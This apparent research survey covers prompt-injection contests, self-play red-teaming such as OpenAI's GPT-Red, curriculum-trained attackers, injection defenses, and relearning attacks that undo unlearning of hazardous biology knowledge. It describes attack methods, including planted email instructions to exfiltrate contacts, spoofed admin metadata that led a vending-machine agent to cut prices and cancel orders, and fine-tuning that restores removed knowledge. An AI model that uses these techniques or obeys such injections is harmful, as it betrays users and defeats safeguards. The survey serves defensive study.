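Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest to attack AI models. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts in three weeks against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts.

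Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, at 0.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 83% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10% against Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's retraining may still have helped, because the same model without it might have done worse. But 12 other models resisted the contestants' attacks better, even though Google had hardened the Gemini 2.5 generation against its own attacks. The contest also covered coding agents and agents that operate a computer, so part of the difference may come from situations unlike the email scenario.

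### More capable models are not always safer

Shi and colleagues found that more capable models are not necessarily more secure. A model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's instructions, and a model that can use more tools gives an injection more ways to do harm. To resist these attacks, a model has to be trained to recognize whose instructions it should follow.

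Newer results fit this finding. *FrontierBreach*, a 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, places attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3 and 50% of the time against the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's stronger models did better. Attack success rates were 22.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of the 22 models listed. The margins of error for the two Gemini 4 models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

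These rates are not comparable with the 2025 series, because PromptArmor used different tasks and attacks and measured different kinds of harm. Measuring how much of the improvement since Gemini 2.5 comes from better resistance would require running the same attack methods on the newer models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes tests of resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, but those tests address a different threat, in which the user is the attacker.

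Google still treats the work as continuous. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a program for Google's office software that combines human red-teaming with a constant search for new attacks. Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on."

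## GPT-Red: an attack model trained at the scale of a production model

Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini start a new search for each model, and the attacker does not improve with practice. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to write attacks. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further with reinforcement learning against other models that were learning to resist its attacks. It then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released to the public.

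Researchers call this kind of joint training self-play. University groups had already tried it on small models.

### Self-play on small models

An attacker that trains against a fixed model tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, which researchers call mode collapse. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang et al., 2023) gives an example in which 55% of an attacker's questions were about stealing and another 23% were about killing.

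Ma and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, kept a collection of attackers and defenders. In each round they trained a new attacker against a mixture of the existing defenders and a new defender against a mixture of the existing attackers, then added both to the collection. They recalculated the mixtures each time so that neither side could gain much by changing its own mixture. They also rewarded new attackers for writing attacks that differed in meaning from earlier ones. Their models had 3 billion parameters, and they ran the experiments on eight GPUs.

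A simpler design has one model play both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless prompt. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving safe answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

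In theory, this design makes every answer safe, according to the model that assigns the scores, if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The argument assumes that a refusal scores 0, harmful answers score less than 0, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to a score below 0, the attacker would use that prompt and push the average below 0, so no such prompt exists. In practice, training does not reach an exact equilibrium, and the scoring model can be wrong.

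In practice self-play helped, but many attacks still succeeded. On a set of disguised harmful prompts, it cut the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% after training against a fixed collection of attacks. Against an automated attack that spreads a request over several turns, self-play lowered the rate only from 76% to 66%. It did make the attacks more varied. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training against fixed attacks but needed no extra GPU memory.

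### What GPT-Red can see and change

Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool for testing draft attacks on the defender. The second tool inserts a draft into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did, often with its token probabilities and comments from models that judge the result. GPT-Red can then revise the draft and try again, up to a query limit, before it submits a final version. In some scenarios it can also write a program that tests many variants of a draft at once.

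In each scenario, OpenAI lets GPT-Red change only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one search result but cannot change how the search tool works. It can edit a market report the user downloaded, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will replace.

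These limits keep the training realistic. An attacker that could edit anything would win with changes no outsider could make, and the defender would train against the wrong threat. Programs and language models therefore check whether each final attack follows the rules, which may include a required format or a maximum length. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward.

GPT-Red still has better access than most real attackers, as some of Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini did.

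### One round of training

Each round has seven steps. The example here is invented, but the steps are OpenAI's.

1. Software picks a task and a defender. Here, a user asks an assistant to summarize this week's emails about a delivery.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal. GPT-Red may rewrite the body of one email, and its goal is to make the assistant send the user's contacts to an outside server.
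3. GPT-Red writes drafts and tests them on the defender. Say three drafts fail and the fourth works, so it submits the fourth. Software discards the test runs.
4. Software checks that the attack follows the rules.
5. It inserts the attack into the email, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. It checks whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task, and assigns the rewards.
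7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI has not published the reward values, but a simple version would use ones and zeros:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the contacts to the outside server | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the planted instruction and writes the summary | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the planted instruction but never writes the summary | 0 | 0 |

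In the last row, neither side gains. One side's gain is therefore not always the other's loss, so the guarantee from the small-model research does not apply to these scenarios. OpenAI often uses directly opposed rewards for simpler scenarios, in which the user is the attacker and a program can check whether the model broke a rule.

Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose GPT-Red attempts the email scenario four times and earns 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The update makes attacks like the successful one more likely and attacks like the other three slightly less likely. If the defender finished its summary in the other three runs, its rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and its update makes its behavior in the first run less likely.

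Over many rounds, the defender learns to resist the attack that worked, so GPT-Red has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in a smaller controlled run, where the attack success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one.

### Tasks, defenders and compute

OpenAI built its attack scenarios from tasks that it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, such as browsing the web, answering questions from a user's email and calendar, and writing software. When the defender calls a tool during one of these tasks, software pauses the task and lets GPT-Red edit the tool's result. Each task already has a way to score the legitimate work, so OpenAI only has to add a check for whether the attacker achieved its goal. It can also turn new training tasks into attack scenarios.

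Some scenarios use images, such as a screenshot with an advertisement that GPT-Red can redraw. If GPT-Red replaces an image the user needs, the new image must keep the relevant facts. Other scenarios are jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to get forbidden help for itself. The score depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Software rejects attempts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for something like a translation.

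A university group could convert tasks the same way, but it would have far fewer of them. AgentDyn, a public benchmark that outside researchers have used to train attackers, contains 560 test cases in three areas.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Defenders that resist different attacks force it to look for each one's weaknesses. To test this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

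Ma and colleagues had already used a population of opponents, but their defenders all came from the same 3-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's defenders included several generations of its own models, up to GPT-5.5.

The amount of compute used to train GPT-Red was new. It was roughly as much as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model in the GPT-5 series, making this the largest publicly described safety training run. OpenAI used some of it on ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using its tools. It is hard to tell how much the extra compute contributed, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had no such training, and do not show how the same recipe would have performed with a tenth of the compute.

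Some of the expertise came from other companies' projects and earlier published research. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, two of GPT-Red's developers, co-wrote the paper on Gemini's defenses. Two others, Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, worked on RL-Hammer, a 2025 method for training attackers by reinforcement learning.

### Tests of the attacker

An attacker that refines its attacks in sequence beats one that makes independent attempts. OpenAI measured this by having a model with no special attack training try to make a GPT-5-series model break a developer's rule. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

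Another experiment tested whether training the attacker makes the defender stronger. OpenAI trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. It then tested the defenders on attacks held out of training. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is the paper's best evidence for self-play, because only the attacker differed between the runs.

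Wallace and colleagues also matched attackers from different points in the run against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, so the attacker was not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it and worse against others.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI copied the scenarios from a public contest in late 2025 and chose GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues reported in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to GPT-5.1. It did better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, but not as well as GPT-Red. Part of the gap between 13% and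 84% therefore comes from testing drafts on the target, and part from GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs built the AI agent that runs the machine. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. One of its messages used false metadata to appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing at the time of the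 announcement.

In a further test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same software to attack a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. The ten tasks all involved stealing data, and each attacker made three independent runs. They progressed at a similar pace on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI had put attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red into the training of several models before GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6 it used the finished attacker, then tested the model in several ways:

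- **A new attack exercise.** GPT-Red attacked each model since GPT-5.3 in the contest scenarios, with the ability to query its target. The success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.
- **Imitated reasoning.** Some attacks contain text that resembles the model's own private reasoning, so the model may treat a planted conclusion as one that it reached itself. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in a hard set of this kind, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.
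- **Material kept out of training.** OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area and the whole area of agentic coding. Across these tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- **Human attacks.** GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from the contest, after OpenAI corrected one grading error.

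Differences between the tests partly explain the apparent contradiction in these results. OpenAI chose many of the attacks in the held-out tests because they were strong, so a higher failure rate is expected. Label errors and ambiguous cases also make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The contest recordings are a weak test because the attacks in them are fixed.

The 4% is an average over attempts, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found any working attack. If attempts were independent, a 4% success rate would give an attacker about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. However, OpenAI ran the exercise without the other safeguards it uses in its products.

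OpenAI changed many other things between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so some of GPT-5.6's resistance to these attacks may not come from GPT-Red. The result does fit the smaller controlled experiment, and GPT-Red's training data included attacks that imitate reasoning. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer, and they tested for unnecessary refusals to check that the model was not just avoiding work.

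Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently described this class of attack in a 2026 paper on how models confuse the sources of the text they read, so finding it did not require a frontier lab.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers cannot use it. The company has described the training loop, but not in enough detail for others to reproduce the run. It describes the compute only relative to its other training runs, whose size it has not published, so outsiders cannot estimate how much compute a copy would need.

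OpenAI also built the scenarios, trained both the attacker and the defender, and graded most of the results. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested against GPT-Red, so part of its improvement could come from learning patterns specific to that attacker. Testing on scenarios outside the training set reduces this concern, but it is not a substitute for testing against a different attacker.

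GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Self-play results on small models suggest that the gap in multi-turn attacks matters, since Liu and colleagues' defenders improved least against those attacks.

### Smaller attackers against GPT-5.6

Outside researchers can still attack GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's paid interface. In September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University did so with an attack model of only 4 billion parameters (*Climbing the Hill*). They attacked two versions, Luna and the more robust Terra, and saw only the models' replies, not their weights or token probabilities.

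The GPT-Red team began with two existing ways to train an attacker. RL-Hammer trains the attacker against an undefended model and a robust one together. PISmith, which some of the team had developed, encourages more varied attempts when successes are rare and gives those successes extra weight. Neither produced a successful attack on Luna or Terra, even with ten tries per test case.

The problem is the one that appears in the email example if all four attempts fail. Every attempt is then equal to the average, so the attacker has no success to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both a success and a failure is

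1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

With eight attempts per group, the chance of at least one success is about 99% when the success rate per attempt, s, is 50%, 8% when s is 1%, and 0.08% when s is 0.01%. PISmith's extra weight on successes does not help when a group has none.

Yin and colleagues' solution is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains on a sequence of harder targets. Before each stage they freeze the attacker and check whether it ever succeeds against the next target. If it never does, they look for an easier one. They trained on one part of AgentDyn and tested on the whole benchmark:

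| Training targets, in order | Tested on | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

The choice of steps mattered a great deal, but a step could be useful even if the attacker still failed most of the time against the next target. After training on GPT-5 nano alone, the attacker failed all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After the extra stage on Luna, it succeeded in about 34 of 1,800 attempts, across 11 of the 180 training tasks. That was enough for further training to raise its success rate on the full benchmark to 45%.

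The attacks also became subtler. The attacker that had trained on GPT-4o mini produced attacks that openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic robust models have learned to reject. Later attacks blended the planted instruction into the user's task.

OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, which could already find some attacks on OpenAI's models, and trained it against defenders of varying strength. These two choices probably avoided this cold start. An easy defender serves the same purpose as an early stage of the curriculum. Yin and colleagues show that a small team can get similar help from a well-chosen sequence of public models.

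Their attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten tries in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a successor to one of its training targets. Against five other models, the rate ranged from 21.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% for a version of DeepSeek V4. Additional training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

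Sol, the most robust version of GPT-5.6, held up much better. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts and 7.3% of cases within ten tries. This outside test broadly agrees with OpenAI's announcement, which gives its main results for Sol. But the team could not afford to train against Sol, and a group with a larger budget might get much further, because the attacker was already as successful against Sol as it had been against Terra before training on Terra. The version also matters for users, because the same attacker succeeded against Luna in most cases.

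Other companies have also trained small attackers for wider use. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model, giving it a written description of each goal and using a language model as the judge. Training improved its attacks even for goals that weren't in its training. Handling new goals therefore doesn't require GPT-Red's scale, although NVIDIA's targets were much weaker than GPT-Red's.

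### When a better attacker does not produce a better defender

OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more robust, but a high attack success rate does not guarantee that result. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, trained defenders on attacks that RL-Hammer and PISmith had found. It used open-weight models so that the researchers could control both the attacker and the defender.

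Against one 4-billion-parameter model, PISmith found a successful attack for 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer for 33%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks, and tested both copies with three new attack methods. The most effective method succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four combinations of model and training method. The test had only 40 tasks, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if more successful attacks made better training data.

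He and colleagues suspect that both attackers repeat a few strategies in different words. The methods reward variety, but they measure it by wording, which an attacker can change without changing its strategy. A defender trained on thousands of rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist only that strategy.

Their remedy keeps a dictionary of strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack diverts its target, and dictionary learning, the same general approach as sparse autoencoders, breaks these descriptions down into recurring elements. Another model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explains a new attack. If E is that score, the attacker's extra reward is

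1 − E if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

A successful attack that the dictionary already explains well, with E at 0.9, earns a bonus of only 0.1, while one that uses a new strategy and has an E of 0.2 earns 0.8. The researchers update the dictionary during training so that the attacker cannot keep earning a large bonus from the same new strategy for long. OpenAI's mixture of defenders addresses the same problem by making a single strategy less useful.

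The defender needs a more detailed reward too. A single score for a whole task doesn't distinguish a model that obeyed the attacker from one that ignored the attack but stopped too early. The researchers know which text is the attack, so they can compare how likely each token in the defender's response is under two instructions, one to ignore the attack and one to follow it. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1, and the defender gets extra reward for writing it. A token that is more likely under the second instruction gets a negative score.

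After ordinary reinforcement learning on the new attacks, the strongest test attack succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model 20% of the time, compared with 47.5% after training on PISmith's data. The full method, including the token scores, also raised the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 62% to 65%. He and colleagues tested larger models with an automated search of up to 248 attempts per task. The search's success rate fell from 70% to 5% against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 92.5% to 10% against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

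These rates may be too optimistic. The search used a 4-billion-parameter model to write its attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it could do better with a larger budget. The search beat SecOPD, an earlier defense for the same Qwen model, 30% of the time, while Yin and colleagues' trained attacker beat it 87% of the time within ten tries. The two teams used different benchmarks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a trained attacker might also find more weaknesses in PIPETTE's defenders.

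PIPETTE also makes only one pass, training its attacker against the original model, so the attacker cannot find weaknesses that appear only after the defender has changed. GPT-Red's self-play can search for these as training continues, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it against PIPETTE's models to compare the two approaches.

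## Unlearning: checking removal by trying to teach the knowledge back

GPT-Red searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model so that no input can bring it out. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still has the knowledge, and a good enough jailbreak can elicit it. But an unlearned model can also lose the ability to express knowledge that remains in its weights, which looks the same from the outside as removal. Researchers try to tell the two apart with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

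### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Most of these tests attack Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper also released 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and about twenty other organizations, most of them universities.

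The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. They cover knowledge that is close to the most dangerous material without including it. The team withheld 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

RMU fine-tunes the model on two sets of text. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers on the hazardous topics, and the retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. The loss is

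L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens.

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The direction u is chosen at random and then held fixed, c sets how far along u the target lies, and α sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose two tokens in a virology paper have activations (2, 1) and (−1, 3), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. Training pushes both toward (6, 8), so the later layers can no longer distinguish them. For a token in a Wikipedia article, the second term penalizes any change in its activations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that pushing activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

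Li and colleagues' earlier version, CUT, steered activations toward those of a novice, using the difference in activations between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism." Further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well, and that the benefit came from making the activations larger.

On Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Accuracy fell much more in related subjects, from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology and from 84% to 46% in computer security.

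CUT also seemed hard to attack. GCG's automated search got the original Yi-34B to answer a hazardous question in fewer than 50 steps, but the model unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500. Linear probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than guessing.

However, none of these attacks changed the weights. In Zephyr-7B, RMU updates only 3 of the 32 layers, so whatever the other 29 store is still there. Li and colleagues ran one fine-tuning attack, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model unlearned with the earlier version of RMU. Training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score. They designed the method for closed models, where the developer can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model, and they left relearning in open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

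### Separating hidden knowledge from new knowledge

A relearning test has four steps:

1. Choose the fine-tuning data. It can be the forget set itself, harmless text from the same field, or text on other subjects.
2. Set the attack budget, which is the number of examples or tokens and the number of passes over them.
3. Choose the learning rate. A rate that is too low changes little, and one that is too high damages the model, so a serious attacker tries several and keeps the best.
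4. Measure the model's score on the removed knowledge before and after, and compare it with the original model's score.

If the fine-tuning data contain the test answers, a higher score afterwards is little evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because a model that had never known the subject would also improve. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by unlearning a whole set of facts, letting the attacker train on one part, T, and testing only on the rest, V.

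The split works only if no fact in T helps anyone guess a fact in V. One of their datasets asks for the years of twentieth-century events. Learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the year in which Pac-Man came out. If unlearning had deleted both dates, training on the first would leave the model no better than chance on the second. If the model had only learned to withhold such dates in general, training on the first could undo that and restore the second too.

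Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with random birthdays for made-up people. When a model that had never seen any of these birthdays was trained on T, its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also removed near-duplicates from the WMDP questions, since a question in T about a hacking tool would have given away the answer to a question in V about the same tool.

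Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The attacker made six passes over T at each of six learning rates, and they averaged the results over two random splits. Besides RMU, they tested gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and training on incorrect answers.

Their headline result is a recovery rate of at least 88%. They define it as

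recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training).

Suppose the unlearned model scores 30% on V before the attack and 66% after it, and the original model scores 75% after the same training. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%, but this is not the share of facts that came back, because a model that guessed every answer would score 25% and still have a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting 25% from both scores gives 41/50, or 82%.

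All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88% on facts the models had learned in pretraining, when unlearning lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the attack recovered most of the forgotten dates.

A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed than a high rate would be that it was only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V, even if V was still there. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which researchers can't divide into independent facts.

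### Ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and Princeton used another way to avoid teaching the answers, fine-tuning on text that did not contain them. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two comparison models, one with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method related to raising the loss on the forget set, and the other with ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous subjects.

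Their best-known attack used only 10 examples from WMDP's biology retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the forget topics. Training made three passes over these examples, one at a time, for a total of 30 steps. Each example had at most 1,024 tokens, so the model trained on at most about 31,000 tokens. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | No attack | 10 retain examples | 5 forget examples | Direction removed, no training |
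|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 50.7% |

The last column is the most direct evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the unlearned and original models on hazardous prompts, found the average difference at each layer, and subtracted that direction while the unlearned model ran. The attack didn't change the weights, so it could not have taught the model anything, yet the model's score returned to the original level.

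By this standard, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training, which is not meant to remove knowledge. NPO held up better against most of the attacks but reduced the model's general ability more.

Doshi and Stickland (2024) similarly found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the performance lost to RMU and another method, LLMU.

### How the test can change the verdict

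In the table above, ten examples of general biology undid more of NPO's unlearning than five examples from the forget set. Those columns differ in both the number of examples and their closeness to the forget set, so a developer who reported only one column could mislead readers about the defense. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully.

Closeness can also reorder the methods. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made 3-billion-parameter models forget facts about celebrities until they answered none of the forget questions correctly. They then fine-tuned each model either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and tested it on forgotten facts outside the training data. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

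| Method | After a tenth of the forgotten facts | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| SSIUU, their own method | 15% | 13% |

Someone who tested only with ordinary instructions would rate RMU about as robust as the new method. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, looks better than gradient difference on one test and worse on the other.

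Testing RMU only with prompts can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearned models by rephrasing questions, translating them and putting irrelevant text in front of them. Hindi filler text raised accuracy to 57.3% on a model unlearned with a method called ELM. Accuracy barely changed with RMU, and the paper describes RMU's removal of knowledge as robust. That result holds for attackers who can only send text, but Łucki and colleagues had already undone RMU's unlearning with 30 training steps.

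Measured accuracy also depends on how malformed answers are scored. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers in that study were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were right. Counting the malformed answers as random guesses lowers overall accuracy to about 30%. Most WMDP tests avoid the problem by taking whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, even if it would have written something else.

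That score still counts each answer only as right or wrong, so it can miss a partial recovery. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives it a probability of 0.15 before the attack and 0.35 after, while A stays at 0.40. The model is wrong both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the next-token loss on the right letter falls from 1.90 to 1.05. Loss on the forget text can overstate recovery, because it can fall when the model has relearned the vocabulary and style of virology papers without recovering any facts.

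Neither number is enough to conclude that the model could help anyone. Łucki and colleagues found text prefixes that restored much of the RMU model's WMDP score but did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation.

Results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the random birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers was below 35%, which is close to guessing. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be shallower and easier to remove, so benchmarks that use invented facts can make a method look more effective than it is. The first version of this experiment had the opposite result because a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger fixed them, and the attack no longer recovered most of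 the information.

### Methods that claim to resist relearning

Researchers have since tried to explain why knowledge returns so easily and to design methods based on the explanation. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. After unlearning, the neurons that supported the answer had changed relatively little, while others had started to suppress it. Their method, SSIUU, penalizes any growth in this suppression, so unlearning has to weaken the supporting neurons instead. It did best overall, but NPO came close on Llama 3.2, with 18% after training on a tenth of the facts. On Qwen 2.5, another 3-billion-parameter model, SSIUU's figure rose from 5% to 29% when the attacker had three tenths of the facts instead of one tenth.

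Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May, looked at directions in the activations. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between tokens, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Existing methods mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning reversed those changes first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change along a direction that an attacker reverses in T steps is about

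1 − exp(−k σ² T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and k is a constant. If the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, then along another with a hundredth of the variance the share is only about 2%. Reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the tail. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the scores on the cybersecurity questions, where the original model had 57.6%:

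| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking is a different unlearning loss, and CIR (Sondej and Yang, 2025) removes dominant directions from the gradients. MCU barely helped when added to RMU. Most of the resistance came from the earlier combination of MLP Breaking and CIR, and MCU added 5.6 points to it. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that the gap between the two columns shrank from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before the attack.

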